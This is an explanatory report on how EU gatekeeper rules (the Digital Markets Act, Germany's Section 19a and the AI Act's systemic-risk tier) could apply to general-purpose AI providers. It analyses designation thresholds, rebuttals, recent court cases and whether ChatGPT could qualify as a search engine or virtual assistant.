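# Gatekeeper designation criteria for general-purpose AI providers

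## What designation is for, and which AI companies it could reach

Gatekeeper designation is a regulator's formal decision that a company, or one of its services, meets a legal test and must follow rules that do not apply to its competitors. The best-known test comes from the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA. Under the DMA, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates large companies as gatekeepers if other businesses need their services to reach customers. Germany has a related status in Section 19a of its competition act. The EU's AI Act has a stricter tier of rules for the most powerful general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and developers can build them into many products.

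Lawmakers wrote the first two tests with search engines, app stores and social networks in mind. The DMA entered into force in November 2022, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Which general-purpose AI providers the three tests can and should reach depends on what designation is for.

### Duties before wrongdoing

Under ordinary competition law, an authority must typically show that a company dominates a market and has abused its dominance before it can order a change or impose a fine. *Regulating artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Hausfeld, gives a recent example. On 4 December 2025 the Commission opened an abuse case against Meta over a policy that shut other companies' AI assistants out of WhatsApp. In February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during a case. The case covers only Meta's policy, so an assistant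 shut out of some other app would need a separate case.

EU legislators objected to this method in the preamble to the DMA. They wrote that it covers only certain kinds of market power, applies after the event, and requires a long investigation of complicated facts in each case. Some companies can also set terms for everyone who depends on them without being dominant in the competition-law sense.

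In designation, the regulator first decides whether a company holds a certain position. Duties then apply to the services named in the decision, whether or not anyone has shown that the company's behaviour did harm. On 8 December 2026 the Commission designated Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure, the first cloud services to come under the DMA. The reasons in the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* all concern the companies' position. The two are the largest cloud providers in the EU, they have led the market for nearly two decades, and their proprietary technology makes it hard for business customers to leave. They have six months to comply and risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they do not, as Kirkwood (2026) reports in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*.

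Germany's version, in force since 2021, falls somewhere between the two methods. The country's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, first establishes that a whole company group is of "paramount significance for competition across markets". It can then prohibit particular practices, such as favouring the group's own products, even in markets that the group does not yet dominate. According to the authority's guide, *Rules for the digital economy*, the company has to prove that a practice is objectively justified. The burden of proof does not shift this way in an ordinary abuse case.

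The DMA has not displaced the older rules on abuse of dominance. In December 2025, the Commission opened an investigation under those rules into Google's use of publishers' content for AI-written search summaries, although Google Search was already a designated service under the DMA. Hausfeld notes that Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said parts of the case could have worked under the DMA but that the traditional route was "much more effective". Duties written in advance work best for practices their drafters foresaw, and new ones keep emerging in AI.

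### Why regulators might not want to wait

The argument for acting before any abuse is that once one company has taken over certain markets, rivals cannot win them back. One reason is network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. A messaging app becomes more useful with every friend who joins, and is useless if none do, however well it works. Another is switching costs, which are the money and time a customer spends, and the data or features they lose, in moving to a rival. Someone who changes banks, for example, has to redirect salary payments and set up standing orders again. Both matter much less where customers can easily use several competing services at the same time, as drivers do when they keep two ride-hailing apps open. This is called multi-homing, and it lets a newcomer win customers who still use the leader.

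A market can tip when network effects are strong, switching costs are high and few customers use several providers at once (multi-homing). Once a company has gained a certain lead, rivals can no longer beat it just by offering a better product. The European Union's legislators wanted the Commission to be able to step in "before the market tips irreversibly". The DMA therefore also covers companies that are not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be. The Commission may impose on these companies only the duties that keep the market open, for example by making switching and multi-homing easier.

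AI assistants may not lock in users the way messaging apps do, since people can use Claude without their friends using it and can put the same question to ChatGPT or Gemini in seconds. Yasar, Chong and colleagues nonetheless argued in *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023) that the early leaders in generative AI would become entrenched unless regulators intervened. They reasoned that a popular assistant collects more feedback from its users and improves faster, and that people whose documents, search and email all run through one company's AI would find it difficult to move their data and projects elsewhere. They wanted the DMA amended to cover generative AI directly. Three years later, their forecast has held up better in some parts of the industry than in others.

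### The layers of general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI reaches the public through several layers of products. The bottom layer is chips and cloud computing. Nvidia designs most of the specialised processors that train and run AI models, and companies such as Amazon rent out data centres full of them. The next layer is the model that runs on this hardware, such as one of Anthropic's Claude models. Developers commonly sell access to a model through a programming interface, or API, which lets another company's software send the model a request and receive the answer. OpenAI sells its models this way, so a travel site can run a customer-service chatbot without training a model. The next layer is the assistant that people talk to directly, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The last is the operating system or app where people find an assistant, such as Google's Android or Meta's WhatsApp.

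Some companies do most of their business in a single layer, as Nvidia does in chips. OpenAI develops models, sells access to them and runs ChatGPT, but it does not control a major phone operating system. Google operates in every layer. It designs its own AI chips, rents out cloud computing, develops the Gemini models, sells access to them, offers the Gemini assistant and controls Android. Companies in one layer often depend on a competitor in another, as in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Assistants that Android users had installed themselves lacked features such as voice activation and the ability to act inside other apps, which were almost exclusive to Google's Gemini. A July 2026 decision requires Google to open those features to rivals.

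Competition also varies widely between layers. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD policy brief, puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, at 90% in 2023, and the combined share of the three largest cloud providers at 74%. Competition among models is much livelier. The number of developers of language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically held such a place for only a few months. That counts against the 2023 forecast of entrenchment, at least for models. However, these figures measure what is on offer, and the OECD concedes that market shares are hard to come by. A model can lose its lead on quality and price and still keep its customers, particularly if it comes preinstalled in a product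 they use every day. For consumer and business applications, the OECD lists much the same risks as Yasar and colleagues, and adds default settings and bundling.

The three legal tests reach different layers. The DMA applies only to core platform services, a list of ten kinds of digital service that includes cloud computing and operating systems but not chips or AI models. The list also includes "virtual assistants", which its drafters devised for products like Amazon's Alexa, and lawyers dispute whether a chatbot belongs in that category. Hausfeld lists seven groups as gatekeepers: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them. In its *DMA Review*, the European Commission committed to assessing whether certain AI services should count as virtual assistants, but by December 2026 it had designated no stand-alone assistant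 under the DMA.

ChatGPT is designated under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which deals with the risks of online services. On 31 August 2026 the Commission placed it in the Act's top tier as a very large online search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the users of its search function at 159.1 million. The designation requires risk assessments and independent audits, but it does not make OpenAI a gatekeeper.

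Section 19a is wider than the DMA in one respect, because the status applies to a whole company group, whatever layers it operates in. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft had this status by September 2024, according to the International Bar Association's *Digital platform regulation*. The AI Act's stricter tier applies only at the model layer, so it can reach a developer with no cloud business and very few customers.

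### Limiting power and limiting danger

The laws differ in reach because they differ in purpose. The DMA and Section 19a aim to limit market power. The DMA's legislators wanted contestable markets, in which rivals can overcome barriers to entry and challenge the leader on the merits of their products, and fair ones, in which a gatekeeper cannot take a disproportionate share of what other businesses create. The AI Act's stricter tier aims to limit harm from very capable models. *Recital 110*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lists dangers that include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health and safety, and a company could cause any of these without having market power.

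A good trigger for one purpose can therefore be a poor trigger for the other. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model belongs in the stricter tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps that a computer performs. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* explains that training compute approximates what a model can do. This makes compute a defensible sign of danger but a weak sign of market power. Suppose a start-up trains a model above the threshold and finds few buyers. The model could help an attacker as much as a popular one could, yet no business depends on it. Now suppose a phone maker puts a modest assistant, trained with far less compute, on every handset it sells. The assistant poses little of the danger that the AI Act addresses, but the phone maker can decide which rival assistants its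 customers see. The two problems also need different duties, because a safety assessment would not help the excluded rivals and a right to move one's data between services would not stop the attacker.

Under the DMA, user numbers matter because businesses need a way to reach those users. Under the AI Act, they are one of several further criteria the Commission can weigh, and they indicate how many people a failure could affect. If fifty million people each use three assistants, a dangerous fault in any one assistant could affect all of them, even though they don't depend on any single assistant.

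### Four indicators and two errors

Four indicators could trigger heavier duties on AI providers. User base is how many people and businesses use a service. Distribution integration is the extent to which a provider's AI is built into, or set as the default in, products that people already use. Access to data is how much information a provider holds that rivals cannot readily obtain, such as records of what people search for or ask an assistant. Ecosystem dependency is how hard it would be for customers and other businesses to leave a provider or do without it.

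A test that uses such indicators can catch a company without power, which then spends money and engineers' time on duties designed for a stronger one. It can also miss a company that has power, leaving rivals and customers to wait for a slow abuse case while the market tips. Moving the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely. The OECD describes the same trade-off in terms of timing, saying that early action may hamper innovation and late action may come after concentration is already entrenched.

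The balance between the risks of designating too early and too late may differ by layer. Where the leading models change every few months, a regulator that designates this year's leader may well burden a company that competitors are about to overtake. In the cloud, where AWS and Azure have led for nearly two decades, waiting is the greater risk. The DMA and the AI Act both provide ways to correct either error. Under the DMA, a company that passes the numerical thresholds can try to rebut the presumption that it is a gatekeeper, and the Commission can designate a company below the thresholds after a market investigation. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, and its provider can later ask for a reassessment.

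| Test | Whom or what it designates | On what evidence | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | A company, for particular core platform services | Turnover or market value, and user numbers; failing those, a market investigation | Keeping digital markets contestable and fair |
| Section 19a (Germany) | A whole company group | An assessment of market position, resources, activity across markets, data, and influence on other firms' access to markets | Stopping large groups from extending or securing their power across markets |
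| AI Act, systemic-risk tier | A general-purpose AI model, with the duties falling on its provider | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision on capabilities and impact | Limiting serious harm from the most capable models |

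## How the Digital Markets Act designates a gatekeeper

Under Article 3 of the DMA, the Commission can designate a company as a gatekeeper either because it meets numerical thresholds or after a market investigation. Both routes use the same three criteria, but a company that meets the thresholds has to show that it doesn't satisfy the criteria, while the Commission has to show that a company below the thresholds does.

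### Three criteria and their numbers

Under the consolidated text of the Digital Markets Act, a company is a gatekeeper if it meets all three criteria in the table. A company that passes the threshold for a criterion is presumed to meet that criterion unless it shows otherwise.

| Criterion | Threshold that creates the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same core platform service in at least three member states |
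| A core platform service that is an important gateway for business users to reach end users | In the last financial year, 45 million or more end users in the EU each month, and 10,000 or more EU business users over the year |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or foreseeably in the near future | Both user thresholds passed in each of the last three financial years |

The financial thresholds apply to a whole company group, while the user thresholds apply to each service separately. Alphabet therefore passes the financial test with any core platform service it offers in at least three member states, and a new one only has to meet the user thresholds for the required period. A start-up has to grow enough to meet both sets of thresholds.

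A company can pass the financial test on either turnover or market value, so it can pass while earning little in Europe. According to the preamble, in the version published by the Council of the European Union, high turnover combined with many users suggests that a company already earns well from those users, and a high market value suggests that it soon could. Both also show that it has the means to strengthen its position, for example by buying other companies. If a company is not listed on a stock exchange, its fair market value counts instead, so a private AI developer could meet the test on one year's valuation. The preamble allows a closer look if a company's value was far below the threshold in earlier years and has since fluctuated more than the stock market as a whole, but not if it has risen steeply and steadily.

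The legislators wanted the end-user threshold to represent a substantial share of the EU's population, and 45 million is about a tenth of it. A business user is a firm or professional that uses the service to offer goods or services to end users, such as a shop that sells through Amazon's marketplace. A chatbot's business users are less obvious. The Commission may update its method of counting as technology changes, but under the preamble it may not use that power to change the thresholds. Shortening the three-year period would take new legislation.

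### Notification and rebuttal

A company must notify the Commission within two months of passing the thresholds and supply the figures for each service. If it fails to notify and then fails to answer a request for information, the Commission can designate it based on the information available. Once the Commission has complete information, it has 45 working days to designate the company. The company then has six months to comply with its duties for the services named in the decision.

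A company may submit a rebuttal with its notification, arguing that it "exceptionally" does not meet the criteria although it passes the thresholds. The preamble allows arguments about the company's absolute size, the number of countries it operates in, how far its user numbers exceed the thresholds, how many years it has passed them, and how important its service is compared with others of the same type. It excludes arguments about market definition (deciding, in competition cases, which products compete with each other) and claims that the company's conduct makes the market more efficient. If the arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption, the Commission can reject them within the 45 working days. If they do, it can open a market investigation, which it aims to finish in five months.

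The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanied its April review of the DMA, counts 15 rebuttal requests. The Commission accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated the other five further. The requests for Google's Gmail and Microsoft's Outlook.com succeeded because email runs on open standards and neither service was an important gateway between businesses and their customers. Apple's requests for Apple Ads and Apple Maps also succeeded. Apple notified both services on 27 November 2025, and the Commission cleared them ten weeks later, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The three rejected requests concerned TikTok, Facebook Messenger and Facebook Marketplace, and the companies challenged all three rejections in court.

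Microsoft's Edge browser, one of the five services the Commission investigated, passed the thresholds, but the Commission decided in February 2024 that it was not an important gateway. Opera, which makes a rival browser, challenged the decision, and the European Union's General Court upheld it on 2 September 2026. The judges accepted that few people used Edge compared with other browsers, and that Microsoft has less control over important parts of Edge because it runs on an engine called Blink. Preinstallation on Windows did not make up for this. The provider of an AI assistant might likewise pass the thresholds and still avoid designation if the assistant comes preinstalled on millions of devices but has few regular users and runs on another developer's model.

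Counting Edge, at least eight of the 15 requests succeeded, which seems inconsistent with the word "exceptionally". The Commission had 23 designated services at the time of the review, so successful rebuttals were a sizeable fraction of the cases. This may mean that the thresholds catch too many services, but the Commission considers them correctly set and sees rebuttal as the way to remove false positives. The burden of a false positive is modest if the Commission accepts the rebuttal, since the company has to collect data and write a legal argument but does not have to change its products. Some gatekeepers and their trade associations complained that the process is opaque and that the Commission does not apply a consistent standard of proof. The courts have considered that standard in TikTok's case.

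### TikTok and the challenger defence

The Commission designated ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, a gatekeeper in September 2023. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Hearing* (2026), ByteDance argued that TikTok had not yet reached the entrenched and durable position that the DMA requires, and that the law was protecting established companies such as Meta from a challenger. The General Court of the European Union (2024) refused ByteDance interim measures in February 2024, heard the case on an expedited timetable in April and dismissed it on 17 July.

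ByteDance also disputed its financial weight, arguing that most of its global market value came from its business in China and that its EU turnover was low. The General Court rejected the argument and let the Commission rely on ByteDance's global market value, according to Lawyers Week's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance*. The same reasoning would apply to an American AI developer that earned most of its money in the United States.

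Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven* (2024) describes ByteDance's further arguments against treating TikTok as an important gateway. They concerned whether TikTok belongs to a wider ecosystem of linked products, its users' use of several platforms, its size relative to other social networks, and its advertisers' low engagement. These arguments failed partly because of how much a company has to prove. LexBlog notes that ByteDance thought mere doubts should oblige the Commission to open a market investigation. The court required arguments that call the presumption into question "with a high degree of plausibility".

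ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which heard the case on 12 May 2026. *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (Foo, 2026) reports that ByteDance's lawyer told the judges that 70% to 80% of TikTok's users also use several other platforms, so businesses can reach them elsewhere. The Commission's lawyer answered that lock-in can occur even when some users are on several platforms, because some groups of users may depend on TikTok. ByteDance also warned that a law meant for entrenched companies was catching fast-growing challengers. According to Courthouse News, the Commission replied that TikTok's rapid growth was the reason to act, since the DMA exists to stop platforms before they become untouchable.

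On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the court, proposed dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026) explains in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that Biondi kept the General Court's standard and said that a company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". The company must submit all its evidence with its notification and cannot add to it in court. But if the arguments meet the standard, the Commission must open a market investigation before it can reject them. The opinion covers only part of the appeal and does not bind the court, which has yet to rule.

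Schrepel, a critic of the DMA, objects that this standard has no basis in competition law. A search of 1,061 judgments found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" in only one, the ByteDance judgment itself. In an abuse case, the authority has the burden of proof, and the company can bring new evidence to court. Schrepel accepts that the difference is deliberate. The thresholds would save little time if raising a doubt were enough to start a five-month investigation. The drawback is that a company with a good but unproven case may have to comply while it litigates, as ByteDance did.

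A fast-growing AI company would probably defend itself much as ByteDance did, by arguing that it is challenging Google, that its users also use other assistants, and that most of its value lies outside Europe. If the Court of Justice follows Biondi, these arguments will rarely prevent designation once the company has passed the thresholds.

### Facebook Marketplace and changes to a service

A company can also escape designation by changing its service. Meta said that Facebook Marketplace, where people buy and sell mostly second-hand goods, did not connect businesses with customers because it was a place for consumers to trade with each other. To tell businesses from private sellers, the Commission counted "power sellers", according to the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2026). These were users in the EU who posted at least 28 listings in some month of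 the year, with at least 80% of them in one category. The Commission acknowledged that this measure might miss some businesses and include some private sellers, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Meta’s Second DMA Compliance Workshop*.

On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the Commission's decision, Meta limited each user to 20 listings a month in a category, and to five for vehicles, car parts and property. Under these limits, no user could still qualify as a power seller, which required at least 23 listings in one category (80% of 28, rounded up). The Commission designated Marketplace anyway, reasoning that it had to assess the last three financial years, 2020 to 2022, and that changes made in 2023 were irrelevant.

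Hirst (2025), in *Meta purged up to 200,000 Marketplace businesses to shed DMA yoke*, reports that Meta removed more than 150,000 EU sellers from Marketplace in December 2023 and January 2024, shortly before asking the Commission to withdraw the service's designation. Meta made the request on 5 March 2024, two days before Meta's duties under the Act began. On 23 April 2025 the Commission found that Marketplace had had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024 and withdrew it from Meta's designation, the first time it had done so for any service.

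Meta continued its court case against the original decision because the withdrawal applied only from April 2025, and Meta had been subject to the duties for 13 months before that. On 3 June 2026 the European Union's General Court annulled the designation of Marketplace. The judges held that the three-year period applies to the numerical thresholds, but that the Commission must use the facts on the day of its decision when it decides whether something is a core platform service. They also found that the Commission had not properly explained why the July 2023 changes made no difference. Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation* (2026) reports that the Commission called the practical effect "limited" because it had already released Marketplace from the duties.

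The ruling could matter more for AI than for Marketplace because AI products change quickly. A chatbot that only answered questions last year may book flights this year. Under the court's reasoning, the Commission should classify the chatbot by what it does now. That can help a company that has removed a feature, as Meta did, and hurt one that has added a feature. The court did not decide whether the users a product had before it became a core platform service count towards the three years. If they don't, a chatbot that became a virtual assistant in 2026 could not meet the three-year criterion until the end of 2028.

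In the same case, the judges rejected Meta's argument that Messenger was merely Facebook's chat function, because Messenger has its own apps, works without the social network and offers businesses its own tools. They also allowed the Commission to count Messenger users who also use Facebook. The same reasoning could apply to a company that offers its assistant both as an app and within its other products, with every user of the assistant counted, however they reached it.

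### Designation below the thresholds

When the Commission investigates a company that misses one or more thresholds, it can weigh the factors listed in Article 3(8):

- the company's size, operations and position;
- the number of business users and end users;
- network effects and advantages from data;
- benefits from scale and from operating across several activities;
- lock-in of users, including switching costs and habits that discourage people from switching or multi-homing;
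- a conglomerate structure or vertical integration, meaning ownership of several stages of production, which might let the company combine data or use its strength in one market to enter another;
- other structural features of the company or the service.

The Commission does not have to use every factor in this list, but it must consider foreseeable developments, such as planned mergers. User base, distribution integration, access to data and ecosystem dependency all bear on factors in the list, but the DMA sets a numerical threshold only for user base. The others can lead to designation only if the Commission investigates and argues the case, which it aims to do within 12 months, with preliminary findings after six.

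Apple's iPadOS, the operating system for its tablets, was the first service designated in this way. Apple was already a gatekeeper and passed the financial test, so iPadOS must have fallen short on user numbers. The Commission designated it anyway on 29 April 2024, less than eight months after the first round of designations. According to the staff document, the investigation showed how much market feedback matters when the numbers are inconclusive. The designation closed a narrow gap. The DMA already covered the closely related system on Apple's phones, so an app developer would otherwise have had rights on an iPhone that it lacked on an iPad.

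The cloud designations of December 2026 followed the same route, because Amazon Web Services and Azure had not met the thresholds either.

### Lighter duties for an emerging gatekeeper

Article 17(4) lists the duties the Commission can impose on a company that is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be. They include letting businesses offer better prices elsewhere, opening operating system features to rivals, and giving end users and business users access to their data in a form they can take to another service. The Commission may impose only those needed to stop the company from entrenching itself by unfair means. The list leaves out some of the DMA's heaviest rules, including the bans on self-preferencing and on combining personal data across services without consent, and the duty to share search data with rivals.

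The difference between the full and limited sets of duties could be large for a young AI company whose assistant gains users very quickly. Under the full set, the company might have to redesign how data moves between the assistant and its other products before it had made a profit. Under the limited set, it might only have to let people export their conversations and let businesses retrieve the data from their dealings with customers. The limited duties would make it easier for users to leave and would cost the company much less if the Commission turned out to be wrong about its future.

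The Commission can impose a lighter set of duties only on designated companies that do not meet all the thresholds. ByteDance described itself as a challenger, but it had met them all, so it received the full set. A company designated early could therefore have lighter duties than one designated only after three years of high user numbers.

The Commission has never used the option, though its April review says that it considers it when monitoring possible candidates. The option is difficult to use because it requires predicting that a company will become entrenched. The preamble suggests high growth rates and market value as evidence, and several AI developers could show both. But the OECD found that a developer usually keeps a leading place among models for only a few months, which suggests that growth alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence would be that users stay with an assistant after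 a rival has released a better one, but that takes time to collect.

### Is three years too slow for AI?

Some respondents to the 2025 consultation on the DMA complained that a three-year look-back is too slow for fast-changing services such as AI platforms, and asked for a shorter one. If a new assistant passed both user thresholds in 2027 and stayed above them, it would complete its third year at the end of 2029. Its provider would have until the end of February 2030 to notify the Commission, the Commission's 45 working days would run until about early May, and the six months for compliance would end in November 2030. That is almost four years after the start of 2027, longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and its designation under the Digital Services Act.

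The Digital Services Act has no such waiting period. It designates services that, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), reach 10% of the EU's population each month. That suits a law about the risks of online services, since a harmful service can do damage in its first month. The DMA's third criterion is about durability, which a company cannot show in one year. If the look-back were a single year, the threshold for an entrenched position would be the same as the threshold for an important gateway, and a chatbot that was popular for one year would count as entrenched.

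The Commission replied to the complaint by saying that the thresholds are set correctly and that qualitative designation covers companies that don't meet them. It saw no compelling reason to change either procedure. The reply is sound in principle, because the Commission can open an investigation at any time, without waiting for three years of figures, and must check at least once a year whether new companies meet the criteria. If it had opened an investigation into the assistant in the example at the start of 2028 and kept to its 12-month target, the duties would have applied by mid-2029, more than a year earlier than under the thresholds.

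The Commission has used qualitative designation for iPadOS, Amazon Web Services and Azure. All three belong to companies that were already gatekeepers for other services, so the Commission has yet to designate a new company this way. The services were also well established, so these cases did not test whether the Commission can recognise a company that is about to become entrenched.

The Commission's cloud investigations opened on 18 November 2025 and ended on 8 December 2026, about three weeks over the 12-month target. The longer delay came before they opened. Cloud computing was on the DMA's list from the beginning, and Amazon and Microsoft had led the market for many years, yet the investigations began more than two years after the first designations. A company below the thresholds has no duty to notify, so the Commission has to notice the problem, gather the evidence and decide that the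 case is worth its staff's time. By April 2026 it had received no notification of a virtual assistant that met the thresholds.

Qualitative designation legally allows the Commission to act early, but does not make early action likely. One remedy would be to require an investigation once a service has exceeded the user thresholds for a shorter period, such as a single year, without presuming that it is a gatekeeper. The Commission would then have to examine a fast-growing AI service while its position could still be challenged, but would have to prove that the service was becoming entrenched. The DMA does not prevent the Commission from adopting this practice now.

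## Which legal category an AI assistant falls into

The Commission can designate a company only for a service in one of the DMA's ten categories of core platform service, whether it relies on the thresholds or on an investigation. The categories are online intermediation services (such as marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. If a chatbot fits none of them, the Commission cannot designate its provider for that chatbot, however many people use it.

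The categories describe what a service does, whatever technology it uses, so an AI product can fall into one even though none of them mentions AI. The closest categories are virtual assistants, search engines, online intermediation services and cloud computing.

### Where chatbots, models and agents fit

EU law defines a virtual assistant as software that can process "demands, tasks or questions", including typed ones, and in response provides access to other services or controls connected devices. Every chatbot processes questions, so the dispute is about whether it provides access to other services. A chatbot that plays a song on Spotify or books a table through a restaurant's system clearly does, but one that only drafts a letter does not. A chatbot that answers with links to websites is a harder case. If links were enough, almost every search engine would also be a virtual assistant,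 and the separate category for search engines would have little purpose. It makes more sense to require that the assistant operate the other service or pass the user's request to it, as ChatGPT does when it works through an app that another company has connected to it.

The DMA takes its definition of a search engine from a 2019 European Union regulation on how online platforms treat businesses. A search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject, and returns results in any format. A chatbot that answers only from what it learned in training does not qualify, but one that searches the web can. It can qualify even if it writes a paragraph instead of showing a list of links, because the DMA's definition of search results includes "a direct answer".

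The Commission already reads the definition this way when it benefits chatbot providers. The DMA requires Google to share search data with rival search engines, and in a decision of 16 July 2026 the Commission specified that AI chatbots with search functions are eligible. A provider that asks for this data has to show that it runs a search engine, so it would struggle to deny that later, when the Commission counts its users for gatekeeper designation.

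An online intermediation service, such as Amazon's marketplace, helps businesses and consumers start direct transactions with each other. Under Article 2 of the 2019 regulation, the service must have a contract with the businesses and let them offer goods or services to consumers. An ordinary chatbot meets neither requirement.

An agent that buys things might be both a virtual assistant and an intermediation service. If someone asks an agent to find running shoes for under €100, and it compares several shops and pays for a pair, it is a virtual assistant because it has given its user access to other services. It is also an intermediation service if the shops have signed up with its provider to sell through it. But if the agent visits a shop's website as a person would, the shop has no contract with the provider and may not know that an agent placed the order. If the provider builds the agent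 into a web browser, the browser category could apply as well.

A model sold through an API fits the DMA's categories worst. Any web search or access to other services has to come from the customer's software. Cloud computing is the closest category. The DMA takes its definition from a 2016 directive, which covers access to a flexible, shared pool of computing resources, and requests to the model run on the provider's computers. But the customer pays for the model's answers and cannot use the computers for anything else.

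Whether the DMA applies to the sale of a model may depend on who sells it. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure, and Amazon sells Anthropic's through AWS. If the December 2026 designations extend to those AI services, Microsoft will have duties under the DMA when it sells a model that OpenAI can sell directly without those duties.

### Who counts as a user

A service that fits a category must also meet the thresholds of 45 million end users and 10,000 business users. An annex to the DMA defines both kinds of user separately for each category. The table summarises five of the annex's rules, which Prighter, a compliance company, reproduces in full.

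| Category | End users counted each month | Business users counted each year |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistant | People who use the assistant in any way, for example by asking a question | Developers who offer an app for the assistant, or a function that makes an existing app accessible through it |
| Search engine | People who use the search engine, for example by making a query | Businesses whose websites are in its index |
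| Online intermediation service | People who use the service, for example by logging in, scrolling or buying | Businesses that list an item or conclude a transaction |
| Cloud computing | Customers who use any of the provider's cloud services in return for payment | Businesses that provide cloud services hosted on the provider's infrastructure |
| Web browser | People who use the browser, for example by entering a web address | Businesses whose websites people visit through the browser, or that offer an extension for it |

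The rules for counting end users are similar across most of the categories, but the rules for counting business users differ. A shop counts as a business user of a search engine once the engine indexes its website, even if the shop does nothing. A developer counts as a business user of a virtual assistant only if it builds something for the assistant. If the shoe-buying agent orders through a shop's ordinary website, the shop has built nothing for the agent and does not count, even if the agent sends it a thousand customers a day. If the provider sold the same agent as a browser, every shop the agent visited could count. As agents get better at using ordinary websites, fewer shops need to build anything for them, so the number of an assistant's business users could fall even as businesses rely on it more.

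Cloud computing shows how much the rules for counting users matter. None of the major cloud providers notified the Commission in 2023, saying they did not meet the thresholds. According to the European Commission, some respondents to its consultation blamed the definitions of end users and business users. Someone who watches Netflix, which runs on AWS, is probably not an end user of AWS, because they deal only with Netflix. The definitions would be just as awkward for a model sold through an API. A travel site that sends its customers' questions to OpenAI's model would not count as a business user, because it is not hosting a cloud service on OpenAI's computers.

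Virtual assistants may have a similar problem. Respondents to the consultation asked the Commission to designate Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant, but none of the three companies had notified the Commission about its assistant by April 2026.

### ChatGPT in two categories

ChatGPT's legal category affects whether it meets the DMA's gatekeeper thresholds. OpenAI passes the financial test because investors valued it at $500 billion in October 2025 and it offers ChatGPT across the EU. The outcome therefore depends on the user thresholds, which ChatGPT has to meet three financial years in a row.

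If the Commission treats ChatGPT as a search engine, it can use the figures that the Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to publish on how many people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function. The monthly average rose from 11.2 million to 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, according to Search Engine Land. It reached 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025 and 159.1 million in the six months to March 2026. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

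If OpenAI's financial year is the calendar year, its 2024 average was well below the threshold of 45 million. The 2025 average was above it, because the April to September average of 120.4 million would put the full-year average at 60 million or more even if nobody had used the search function in the other six months. By the same reasoning, 2026 will also be above the threshold, so 2027 could be the third year. OpenAI would then have to notify the Commission by the end of February 2028, and its duties would begin around November 2028.

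This estimate assumes OpenAI's figures are close to what the DMA's method would produce. OpenAI says it calculates them only for the Digital Services Act and nobody should use them for other purposes. Under the DMA's annex, a company bases its count on signed-in users, where it has that data. It must also estimate how many people use the service without an account, for example from cookies, and avoid counting the same person twice on a phone and a laptop. These differences would have to reduce OpenAI's latest figure by more than three quarters to bring it below 45 million.

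A search engine should easily meet the threshold of 10,000 business users. OpenAI does not publish how many EU businesses have websites in its index, but a service that in principle searches all websites very likely includes at least that many.

If the Commission treats ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, everyone who asks it a question counts as an end user, whether or not ChatGPT searches the web to answer. OpenAI does not publish this total for the EU, but it can't be lower than the number of people who use the search function. ChatGPT would therefore pass the end-user threshold in 2025 and 2026, and may well have passed it in 2024.

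The number of business users is much less certain. It depends on how many developers in the EU offer apps for ChatGPT, which is not public either, and on who counts as a developer. In January 2024 OpenAI opened a store where people could offer customised versions of ChatGPT. If businesses that offered these count, ChatGPT may have had 10,000 business users in each year since 2024. OpenAI would then have to notify the Commission by the end of February 2027, a year earlier than for a search engine. If only companies that connect their own software count, ChatGPT might not have reached 10,000 in any year.

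If ChatGPT is classified as a search engine, it would probably pass both user thresholds already and would only have to keep doing so until the end of 2027 to meet the three-year condition. If it is classified as a virtual assistant, it could meet that condition sooner or not at all.

The category also determines which duties apply. If the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, OpenAI would have to give rival search engines data on what people search for and click on. If it designated ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, OpenAI would have to let other companies' services work with the assistant as well as OpenAI's own do, and make it easy for users to change default settings that steer them towards OpenAI's products.

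The Commission might be able to place one assistant in two categories. Under the annex, services that a company offers together are separate if they belong to different categories, and a person who uses both counts towards each. The Commission could therefore treat ChatGPT's search function as a search engine and the rest as a virtual assistant. OpenAI could not avoid designation by arguing that its users are divided between the two.

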